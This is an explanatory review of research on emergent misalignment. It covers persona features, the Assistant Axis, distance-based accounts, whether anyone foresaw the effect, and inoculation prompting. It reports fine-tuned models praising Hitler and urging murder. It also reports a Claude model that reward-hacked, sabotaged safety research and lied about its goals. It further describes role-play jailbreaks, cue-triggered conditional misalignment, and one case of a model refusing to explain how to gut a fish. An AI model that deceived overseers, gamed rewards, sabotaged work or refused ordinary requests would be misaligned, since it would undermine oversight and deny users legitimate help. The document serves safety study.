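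In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn the narrow solution only with an extra loss term based on how much two probability distributions differ. General misalignment achieved a lower loss, withstood perturbations better and had more influence on the model's predictions of pre-training text. If the general character fits the examples at least as well as the narrow one, more examples won't favour the narrow one.

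### An axis for the Assistant

The theory requires models to represent the Assistant in the same way they represent other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested this in three open-weight models. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions in which the averages differed most.

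In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical figures, such as bards, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The model's ordinary way of answering was close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues then defined an "Assistant Axis" more directly:

axis = average activation as the Assistant − average activation across the other roles

Steering along this axis changes the identity the model gives. Without steering, Qwen 3 32B still gave its name as Qwen when it was instructed to act as a debugger. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience.

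The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. The researchers extracted it from finished assistants and used it to steer two models that had only been pre-trained. When completing the sentence "My job is to", the steered models more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant. This is good evidence for the theory's claim that developers build the Assistant out of characters the model has already learned.

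Moving away from the Assistant also makes harmful answers more likely. Lu and colleagues gave a model a role, let it answer a harmless question, and then asked a harmful one. The further its first answer was from the Assistant, the more often it went along with the harmful request (the correlations were 0.39 to 0.52 in size). The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character but doesn't identify the character it has adopted. An angel and a demon, for example, are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

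The researchers could also hold a model in place by correcting its activations h whenever they fell below a threshold τ along the axis v:

h becomes h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

This cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark scores. They conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant, since emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI made the models drift from it.

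These experiments show that models have the kind of internal space the theory assumes, but because none of them involved harmful fine-tuning, they don't show that emergent misalignment is a movement within that space. OpenAI has more direct evidence that it is, having found that fine-tuning on bad advice suppresses assistant features and that restoring one of them repairs the model.

### Is there anything behind the character?

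Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their theory covers. Their main concern is whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behaviour. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, the model is like a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, and the Assistant is a mask it could take off.

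They also describe an intermediate position, in which training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. If it switches, it misleads the user even though neither character is lying, and an auditor searching for a dishonest persona would find none.

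An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished user message in which a coin toss decides whether the user asks a probability question or asks for help poisoning a city's water. The model wrote the result that led to the probability question 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the same model before its assistant training typically gave each result about half the time. A shoggoth with the Assistant's preferences would explain this, but so would traits of the Assistant leaking into other text, and Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle much.

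Marks and colleagues explain apparent counterexamples in a way that makes the theory hard to refute. Claude Haiku 4.5 once contradicted itself repeatedly about whether 3 + 5 = 8, and strings of gibberish can make some models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model is still simulating the Assistant, but badly. That may be right, but to make the theory testable, its supporters would have to specify in advance which behaviour could *not* be explained this way. Marks and colleagues also note a possible bias in the evidence from inside models. If features inherited from pre-training are easier to interpret than new ones, researchers will find a disproportionate number of inherited features.

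### The same search in four open models

Vetter and colleagues found similar changes in persona features to those in GPT-4o when they fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. After fine-tuning, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, and features for refusal and for being an assistant became less active.

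The researchers chose 126 features that looked relevant and used each to steer a model fine-tuned only on harmless data. Of these, 25 made the model misaligned while its answers stayed coherent. The table compares the best feature in each model with the most harmful fine-tuning run.

| Model | Most effective feature | Misaligned when steered | Misaligned after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.08% | 35.00% |
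| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.00% | 27.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.58% | 22.92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.25% | 24.58% |

Gemma 3's feature closely resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona. It is active when a user tries to make the assistant "evil" or "uncensored". In three of the models, the researchers also tried features chosen at random from those that had changed most, and these caused almost no misalignment.

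The 62% shows that this feature has a strong effect, but not that fine-tuning works through it. A better test is to suppress a feature in a misaligned model and see whether the model recovers. Subtracting a Gemma 2 feature for megalomaniac declarations reduced misalignment to about 1%. But subtracting the features that best misaligned Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably repair the models. How much a feature rose during fine-tuning also didn't predict how well it worked in steering. So at least some of the features that can cause misalignment are not responsible for it in a particular model.

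To find out where the features come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. They found many fictional villains, accounts of coercion and sarcastic opinion pieces. Such text might have taught the models to represent bad characters, so they tested whether fine-tuning on it would bring those characters out. The fine-tuning mostly made the models incoherent. When the training data paired suitable prompts with human-written documents as answers, the highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time.

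The result changed when GPT-4o-mini wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents. Gemma 3 then gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time, and fewer than 10% were incoherent. With pairs inspired by random documents, the misalignment rate was 3.96%, so the content mattered as well as the form.

Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning ties a persona the model already has to the role of assistant. On this view, a cruel answer to a user is evidence about how the assistant behaves, which a web page about a villain is not. This fits the persona theory well, but the successful data, unlike the web pages, were both written as answers and written by a language model, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. The web pages were also a substitute for the models' own pre-training data, which are not public, so nobody has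 shown that such documents created the features.

### Misalignment fades with distance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of evil personas obscures a simpler pattern, which is that a fine-tuned model behaves worst on prompts that resemble its training data. They collected 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, all of which a model could answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each prompt was from the training data inside the original model:

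distance = 1 − cos(activations on the prompt, average activations on the training prompts)

They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average Spearman correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. It would be −1 if harm always fell as distance grew. In the original models the correlation was only −0.07, so nearby prompts had little tendency to get more harmful answers before fine-tuning.

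This correlation is probably somewhat exaggerated. Li and colleagues report the layer with the best result for each model, though they found the pattern in many layers. They also averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, which removes a lot of noise. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, also found that activations before fine-tuning predict alignment afterwards, but the predictions explained only 22% to 52% of the variation in scores.

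The judge is another weakness, because its scores correlated at only 0.60 with the researchers' own on 200 answers they scored by hand. Random errors would normally hide a real pattern, but a systematic bias could create a false one. In the three datasets of bad advice, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, and they also give a model more room to say something awful. The insecure-code dataset didn't have this problem and still showed the pattern.

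Li and colleagues also changed the format of training data while keeping the content. In one dataset that causes emergent misalignment, the assistant merely expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They rewrote answers like this as computer functions that return the same sentence. Changing the format of this and two other datasets reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Data written as advice, which look more like the test questions, caused more misalignment than the same content written as code.

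Li and colleagues most directly challenge the idea that all misaligned models share one internal direction of misalignment. Soligo and colleagues had earlier found nearly the same direction in models trained on different kinds of bad advice. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* also reports that training on different narrow tasks changes the weights in similar ways. Li and colleagues confirmed that the directions are similar when the training data has the same format. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

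In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. This was a single test on a model that was not very misaligned to begin with. Still, a developer who used a direction from one fine-tuned model to repair another could make the second model more misaligned.

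Finally, Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the original models instructed to be evil. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75. With evil instructions it was −0.08, so they argue that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona. But the models differed widely. In Olmo, the correlation was about the same in both cases (−0.65 and −0.66), while in Gemma 3 it was strongly positive with evil instructions.

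Distance also fails to explain some large effects. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question typically made its harm scores vary by 50 to 75 points, and distance hardly predicted whether the scores would rise or fall. A direction fitted to the model's earlier answers predicted this better. Neither account predicts the instability itself, since a model with a villain persona shouldn't become harmless because of a stray token.

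### Nearby features and blurred characters

Another explanation does without characters altogether. Vetter and colleagues summarise work by Minegishi and colleagues (2026), who argue that fine-tuning data cause emergent misalignment when the features they activate lie geometrically close to toxic ones. This builds on superposition: because the directions for different concepts aren't quite at right angles, they overlap. If training adds an amount c along a direction φ₁, the activation along another direction φ₂ changes by

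c × (φ₁ · φ₂)

If two feature directions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3, adding 10 units of "reckless medical advice" also adds 3 units of a neighbouring toxic feature. This increase comes only from the overlap between the directions, so it would be zero if their dot product were zero.

In their distance account, Li and colleagues compare training prompts with test prompts to predict where a model will misbehave. Minegishi and colleagues instead compare the features in the training data with toxic features to predict which data will cause the misbehavior.

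Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, accept that training can select a darker character but argue that it also damages the model's ability to play any character. They had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, ten times per question, on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers. This rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

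The characters also became less consistent. For 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, the insecure-code model's repeated answers differed by at least four points. This happened for two combinations in the secure-code model and none in the original. A darker Assistant could explain the extreme answers, but it less easily explains why the same character's answers to the same question vary so much. The insecure models showed no clear loss on a general knowledge test, so they had not just become worse at everything.

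Inside Qwen3-235B, the researchers recorded activations for 1,000 characters and measured how many directions the differences between them used:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. The formula gives 3 if the variation is split equally among three directions and 1 if it is all along one. The result was lower after training on insecure code than in the original model or the one trained on secure code, most clearly in the last layers. However, there was only one training run per dataset. Much of the inconsistency also appeared after harmless training, which reduced the measure of consistency by 60% on average, compared with 75% for insecure code.

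### Where the accounts conflict

Marks and colleagues propose that training leaves the model with a range of possible Assistants, which each conversation narrows further. A question that resembles the bad advice in training cues the character who gave it, so one would expect misalignment to fade as questions become less like that advice. The results of Li and colleagues fit this theory, but they contradict the idea that fine-tuning replaces a good assistant with an evil one.

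The distance account is incomplete without something like a persona. Secure and insecure code can answer very similar requests, so the two datasets can be at almost the same distance from a question about marriage, yet only training on insecure code makes the model recommend murder. Distance can predict how far the effects of training will spread, but not what those effects will be, which depends on the answers in the training data.

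Findings conflict on whether misaligned models share an internal direction. Part of the conflict may come from how researchers calculate these directions. If they average the activation differences in a whole model, the result can include changes in format and style as well as character. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o became more active after training on insecure code and also after training on bad advice, so two models could share it even if their average directions had little in common. The method of calculation wouldn't easily explain why removing the insecure-code direction made Olmo worse.

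Persona features therefore explain well why narrow training produces villainous behaviour in particular, and the evidence that they help cause it now comes from several model families. They don't explain why the same content has half the effect in another format, or why a few random tokens can change the answer.

### An experiment to separate them

To test whether emergent misalignment depends on distance from the training prompts or on persona selection, researchers could fine-tune two copies of one model on the same vulnerable code. The user would ask for ordinary code in one copy's training prompts and for a vulnerable example to teach a class in the other's. Researchers would then compare the copies only on test questions equally far from both sets of prompts. Both should be equally misaligned if distance alone matters, whereas only the copy trained on ordinary requests should be misaligned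 if the implied character matters. Repeating the test at several distances would show how quickly the character's influence fades.

Researchers could train a second set of copies on the malicious-looking data while holding the known persona features at their original levels. If the models stayed aligned, the features would be necessary for emergent misalignment. If the models still became just as misaligned, the features would be only one way of producing it.

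One could test the geometric account against the persona account by finding a harmless feature that lies close to a toxic one, even though no type of person connects them, and fine-tuning a model on text that activates the harmless feature. Only the geometric account predicts that this would cause misalignment. Such a pair may be hard to find, since a model might place two features close together because the same characters tend to have both.

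## Did anyone foresee emergent misalignment or its persona features?

All these explanations came after the discovery. To find out whether anyone could have predicted it, Betley and colleagues ran a survey before they published. Researchers who didn't know the results read a long list of possible outcomes, which mixed the real ones with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, the senior researcher on the project, reported that respondents found the real outcomes highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his account in *On Emergent Misalignment*, alongside many other reactions from the first days.

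Asking people in advance avoids hindsight bias, and hiding the real results in a list makes them harder to guess. Respondents shown only one outcome might have assumed that it had happened, since few people run surveys about uninteresting results.

The survey is still weak evidence. Evans called it "little" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview from mid-2026, and he didn't give the number of respondents or their surprise ratings for the invented outcomes in either account. For example, an average surprise rating of 8 out of 10 for the real outcomes would mean a lot if the invented ones averaged 4, but almost nothing if they also averaged 8. A respondent could also have expected some misbehaviour outside coding and still been surprised by the outcome involving Hitler, because a specific outcome is less likely than the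 general kind it belongs to. The survey is therefore better evidence about specific forecasts than about general ones.

In the same interview, Evans said he was "not really aware of some kind of theoretical model or conceptual argument" that predicted the effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome". His admission carries some weight because he could easily have claimed the result as further evidence that training goes wrong.

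Other people said afterwards that the result was obvious. In the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, one referee first called the observations original but of questionable significance. In the second round, the referee wrote that the result "isn't surprising", because researchers had found in 2024 that a single direction inside language models controls refusal. Another referee found the spread from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising".

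The 2024 finding suggests that a small change could stop a model from refusing requests on any subject. But the insecure-code model usually still refused harmful requests, and it gave malicious answers to harmless ones. Mowshowitz considered the 2024 finding when the emergent misalignment results came out, and concluded that it gave no reason to expect a model to start praising Hitler.

### Found by accident

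Evans told Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on AI risk, that no theory led his team to look for the effect. They were studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour, and needed a behaviour to test. Evans suggested insecure code, using data from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, a study of models with hidden harmful behaviour. Models fine-tuned on this data did report that they sometimes wrote vulnerable code.

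The researchers also asked the models to rate their own alignment from 0 to 100, and the scores were much lower than the original model's. Jan Betley wondered whether the low scores were accurate, so he asked open-ended questions, such as which historical figures the model would invite to dinner. At first, Evans was sceptical of the egregious answers because heavy fine-tuning on a narrow task can simply break a model.

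Scenario-based analysis contributed to the discovery. Evans says he studies what models know about themselves partly because a model might develop a goal its developers never intended, and could then tell them about it. The insecure code also came from research on a kind of failure that people feared. These concerns brought the team close to the discovery, but gave them no reason to ask a coding model about unrelated topics such as dinner guests.

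Alex Turner of Google DeepMind suggested that nobody had found emergent misalignment earlier because it either occurs only in better models or is hard to induce. Mowshowitz thought it more likely that people rarely trained models to act against their users, and that those who did never checked for wider effects. Later evidence favours Mowshowitz. Training on insecure code is less effective at inducing the effect in weaker models, but training on bad advice misaligned a model with only half a billion parameters, so someone with the right data and tests could have found the effect in a small model.

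### Models that play characters

The best case that anyone foresaw emergent misalignment or its persona features rests on a view of language models that several writers set out in 2022 and 2023. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model can predict text better if it infers the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote it. *Simulators*, published the same year by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguishes a language model from the characters it simulates, which can have goals even if the model has none. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described chatbots as playing a role, and Hubinger and colleagues asked in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) how people could safely get useful work out of a system that only predicts.

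One can derive emergent misalignment from these ideas by reasoning that harmful answers are evidence that the assistant is a malicious character. The persona selection model later made this reasoning explicit, and Evans now explains the effect in much the same way. He adds that an assistant who is sneaky about Python but ethical about everything else would have a very strange personality, which would hardly appear in the pre-training text. The main ideas behind this explanation were available in 2023.

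However, nobody is known to have written down this conclusion beforehand, and the same ideas were compatible with other conclusions. For example, the model might have ended up playing an incompetent programmer, who would give poor advice about a marriage but wouldn't recommend murder. Even janus thought that very few people would have expected the result. Mowshowitz wrote afterwards that one part had been expected, that language models pick up on the mood of their input and respond to it. That is at most a general forecast, and the same seems true of all these ideas.

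*The Waluigi Effect* (2023), an online post by Cleo Nardo, came closest. Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Luigi, a video-game hero. Nardo argued that training a model to have a good trait makes it easier to bring out the opposite. Specifying a well-behaved character takes a lot of information, but reversing that character takes very little more, and fiction is full of heroes with villainous counterparts.

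This specifies a direction, so it is more than a warning about odd generalisation. A reader could have tested it by training a well-behaved assistant to break one rule and checking whether its other good behaviours reversed too. When the insecure-code results appeared, the essayist Gwern asked whether they were finally hard evidence for the Waluigi effect. But the Waluigi post was mainly about chatbots that change character during a conversation. It didn't say that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset would have the same effect, so it remains a general forecast, though an unusually informative one.

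Its mechanism also has less support than its conclusion. Betley and colleagues produced misaligned answers from a base model that had never been trained as an assistant, so there was no good assistant to turn into its opposite. Mowshowitz also objected that developers teach assistants many useful habits that are neither good nor evil, and that these don't seem to reverse. He thought the model was reversing norms in general, including some that its developers had never mentioned, such as an aversion to the number 666.

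### A threat on a list

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had named misaligned personas as a danger about a year before the discovery. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he recalls a presentation from the beginning of 2024 in which he listed three threats and gave each a probability of being catastrophic:

| Threat | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Pre-training at sufficient scale produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% |
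| Reinforcement learning selects misaligned personas | 10–15% |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world selects misaligned agents | 20–25% |

He worded the second as "we inadvertently select for misaligned personas". This general forecast mentions personas, which few other warnings did, but it concerns reinforcement learning, whereas Betley and colleagues trained on written examples. It also doesn't specify which training would select a bad persona, or that a narrow task would be enough. The experiments can't test the 10–15% figure, because it is the probability of a catastrophe, not of the phenomenon. The only evidence used here for the list is Hubinger's own account, written about two years after the talk.

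A later Anthropic experiment fits his description better. As Evans explained to 80,000 Hours, the researchers trained a Claude model with their usual reinforcement learning on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it became broadly misaligned. When they used it for safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. A reader of Hubinger's list could have designed something like this experiment in 2024.

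Scenario-based analysis therefore deserves some credit here, unlike for grokking or attention sinks. Hubinger started from ways training could end in catastrophe, and one of them involved the right class of phenomenon. But he thought catastrophe was more likely to come from the third threat, the traditional worry about agents that seek power to reach long-term goals.

One of the referees also pointed out that most writing about misalignment assumes a system would harm people as a means to some other end, such as its own survival. But some of the insecure-code model's answers express pleasure in human suffering for its own sake. Betley and colleagues agreed in their reply that there was plenty of evidence of bad behaviour for its own sake, but doubted that it was meaningful to speak of the model's goals. In one of their tests, it made no important difference whether the prompt promised points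 or took them away.

Both referees also raised *goal misgeneralisation*, a well-known concern before 2025, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the one its developers meant, and pursues it in new situations. In the standard cases, the training feedback is correct and the system draws the wrong lesson from it. The insecure-code examples, however, were bad to begin with, and the surprise was how far the model generalised from them.

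### Predictions after the first result

The insecure-code results came out in February 2025, and OpenAI's work on persona features followed later that year. People writing between the two could still have predicted the mechanism, but the behaviour was already known.

Several people guessed roughly the right explanation. The pseudonymous writer roon was surprised by how far the model generalised but not by the misalignment, reasoning that a chatbot's persona comes from its later training combined with the characters available in pre-training. The futurist Anders Sandberg thought the stereotyped villainy looked like a persona chosen to fit the training data. Yudkowsky proposed that the model has one central way of telling good from evil, which the fine-tuning had reversed. Mowshowitz doubted that any particular persona was involved and expected a general attraction to doing the wrong thing,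 expressed through various cartoon villains.

OpenAI's search supports parts of each guess. The most effective feature represents a type of character, as roon and Sandberg would have expected, and adding it alone misaligns the model, which fits Yudkowsky's guess. But nine other features also misalign the model, including ones for sarcastic advice and the opposite of common sense, which are closer to Mowshowitz's idea. None of the guesses was a complete, specific forecast. Nobody predicted, for example, that the most effective feature would respond to jailbreaks or become more active before the model visibly misbehaved.

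People also predicted the results of further experiments, and some of these predictions were specific enough to check. Mowshowitz listed testing a base model as the most important next step. He discussed it with Claude 3.7, which put the chance of seeing emergent misalignment there at 85%, and Betley and colleagues later saw it. janus expected the effect to be shallower in weaker models and stronger in more capable ones, which has mostly held. GPT-4.1 became misaligned more often than GPT-4o, and in experiments by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, the rate of misalignment rose with model size in every family except Gemma.

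Persona theory has also led to a new finding. Evans told Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) that his team wanted to know whether a model could become misaligned without any bad behaviour in its training data. They wrote 90 answers to harmless personal questions, such as ones about favourite composers, which together fitted only Hitler. After fine-tuning on them, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the data contained no politics. The same method worked with US presidents. The idea of a persona seems to have suggested the experiment, though Evans describes a question the team asked, not a recorded prediction.

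So forecasting became easier once there was one example to reason from. Li and colleagues go further and call emergent misalignment "expected generalization", because distances inside the original model predict which prompts will get the worst answers. But they already knew that the training would cause harm. Their method ranks prompts by how strongly the training will affect the answers, so someone who used it in 2024 would still have had to guess that the answers would become malicious.

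### An alien or a villain?

People who always expected training to generalise in strange ways can see emergent misalignment as one more example. In their view, the only safe prediction was that developers wouldn't get what they wanted. The particular form of this failure is an accident, and researchers will find other oddities in other experiments. If they are right, it would be a mistake to concentrate on preventing this one, because the real problem is that we can't predict or control how models generalise.

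The survey supports the claim that we predict badly, but the expectation behind that claim is so broad that very few results would have counted against it. People who held it might equally have predicted a model that tampers with its own reward, or one that follows a moral principle no human would recognise. Neither is much like a model whose answers express a wish to have dinner with the Nazi leadership.

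Others think the form the misalignment took is the most informative part. Much early writing on AI risk imagined an alien optimiser, a system with goals no person would have, which harms people only because they are in its way. The insecure-code model behaves more like a film villain, and this behaviour seems to come from descriptions of bad people in the pre-training text. If misalignment usually looks like this, developers are in a better position than they feared, because they can recognise it and have some idea where it comes from.

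The villainous persona may be partly a product of how researchers looked for misalignment, though. When Filan remarked that the published answers seemed campy, Evans replied that his team had chosen some of them for being amusing, and that he wasn't sure most of the misaligned answers were like that. The graders were also looking for recognisably evil answers. If fine-tuning had changed how a model weighs evidence, or made it slightly less careful with strangers, the same test might have detected no misalignment. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, pointed out that it is hard to notice side effects of fine-tuning without knowing to look for them.

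Some of the generalisation isn't very human either, since a model can learn to misbehave only when a topic involves the sea. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, in which case they included something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

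Yudkowsky thought the result was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If good traits are linked, even one as technical as writing secure code, people may get more useful work out of AI systems before one becomes dangerous. He didn't think this changed the final outcome. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from the online supplement to his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the result "a positive update, albeit a minor one".

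The supplement gives two reasons for the word "minor". The first is that whatever the model represents as goodness probably only correlates with real goodness, and the two could diverge if a superintelligence pursued its version hard. As a small example of bad moral judgement, the supplement cites Llama 2 refusing on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. The second reason is that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. If light fine-tuning can make a model profess either virtue or vice, the mechanism that chooses between them is what matters, and nobody knows how to make that mechanism robustly good.

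Alex Turner saw the same result as bad news. He already believed that good behaviour generalises well, because developers had found it relatively easy to make models both helpful and harmless, so the only new information for him was that bad behaviour can spread in a way nobody expected. He also inferred that pre-training influences a model's final values more than he had thought. That would make it more expensive to improve alignment by trial and error, because pre-training is the most expensive stage to repeat. Turner and Yudkowsky agree that a model's traits are linked, and differ mainly in what they had expected.

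Another dispute concerned the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Yo Shavit thought the result showed that the thesis describes reality poorly, since training seems to change a model's values in groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, replied that this was a straw man. The thesis was an answer to people who claimed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover the moral law and follow it, and a model that turns evil after training on 6,000 coding examples does not support their claim.

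The theatrical villain may also be temporary. Hubinger repeats an argument he and his co-authors made in 2023, that the personas training selects will change as models improve. A weak model can imitate a rogue AI from fiction convincingly, but a real superintelligence only poorly, so training rewards the fictional character. A more capable model could imitate the superintelligence well enough to score higher, and if that persona were misaligned, it would probably be much better at hiding it. This implies that misaligned models will become less theatrical, which people can check. The Claude model that learned to cheat was already somewhat less theatrical. It told users that its goal was to be a helpful, harmless assistant, after writing in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible.

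## What have developers changed because of persona features?

Anthropic's experiment with a Claude model that learned to cheat has changed how the company trains its models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues, who ran the experiment in 2025, wrote that Anthropic had begun to use *inoculation prompting* in Claude's production training. The technique adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompt. According to the persona theory of Marks and colleagues, this should work because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice.

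### Asking for the bad behaviour

Two teams tested this idea separately in 2025 and then agreed on a name for it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried it on harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. They then repeated the training with the system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) "You always speak in Spanish". When they tested the model without this prompt, it almost never spoke Spanish but still often wrote in capitals.

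Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the training data less surprising. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, which means a loss of 4.6. If the instruction raises the probability to 50%, the loss is only 0.7, and changing how the model behaves in general can reduce it much less. To test this, they taught a smaller model to associate made-up characters with certain habits. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them.

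The same method works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art. A prompt saying that the model's code often has subtle errors also worked for insecure code, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors failed, so a difference between the training and test prompts isn't enough. But the inoculated models still had the narrow habit they were trained on, even without the instruction.

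In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the narrow habit itself. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on coding answers that all cheated by hard-coding the result the test expected. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions than before fine-tuning, probably because it still learned useful things from the cheating answers, such as proper code syntax. In other models, inoculation reduced agreement with users' wrong answers, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and toxic replies to Reddit posts.

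The method is sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues found that prompts tended to work better the more reliably they produced the bad behaviour in the original model, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no prompt produced cheating beforehand, so they couldn't use this rule to choose one.

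Inoculation also had side effects. Two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked to, and one of these also complied more often with harmful requests in general. Most of the prompts that reduced agreement with wrong answers slightly lowered accuracy on the mathematics task. Wichers and colleagues also inoculated models against behaviour absent from the data. Performance on the tasks didn't fall significantly, but a model trained on Reddit replies got worse at following instructions.

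The most important limitation is that developers must know about the bad behaviour before training, because they have to write a prompt that asks for it.

### Reward hacking in Claude's training

Tan's and Wichers's teams fine-tuned models on finished answers, while MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that with inoculation, cheating led to 75–90% less misalignment.

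Ordinary safety training had less consistent results. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained the cheating model further with human feedback on chat-like prompts, and it no longer showed misalignment on chat-like tests. But on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out tasks with tools, up to 70% of the misalignment remained.

One version of inoculation also failed. The researchers took finished episodes of cheating, rewrote the prompts to permit cheating, and fine-tuned a model on the edited episodes. The model still became misaligned, especially on agentic tests. In the successful version, the prompt already permitted cheating when the model produced the answers it was then trained on.

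Anthropic has had a similar problem outside such experiments. Like OpenAI, it makes "helpful-only" models, which it uses to measure dangerous capabilities. Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours that some of these had unintended malicious tendencies of their own. Anthropic doesn't release these models, but it uses them to develop new ones.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

The 70% that survived on agentic tests is an example of what Dubiński and colleagues call *conditional misalignment*. A model behaves well on standard questions but becomes broadly misaligned when the prompt resembles its training data. They tested several ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment, first with the usual questions and then with a cue added:

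| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | near 0% | 0.41% |
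| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Answer is for a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing good data with the insecure code hid misalignment more than it removed it. GPT-4o seemed aligned on the standard questions even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. Training on good data after the insecure code worked much better. The remaining rate of misaligned answers was small, at 0.41% compared with zero for the original model, and most of those answers came from two of the eight questions.

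The last row qualifies Betley and colleagues' finding that a model stays aligned if users ask for the insecure code. This holds for ordinary questions, but GPT-4.1 could still become misaligned when a question came with a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

After inoculation, the cues that bring misalignment back can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The model became misaligned again under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

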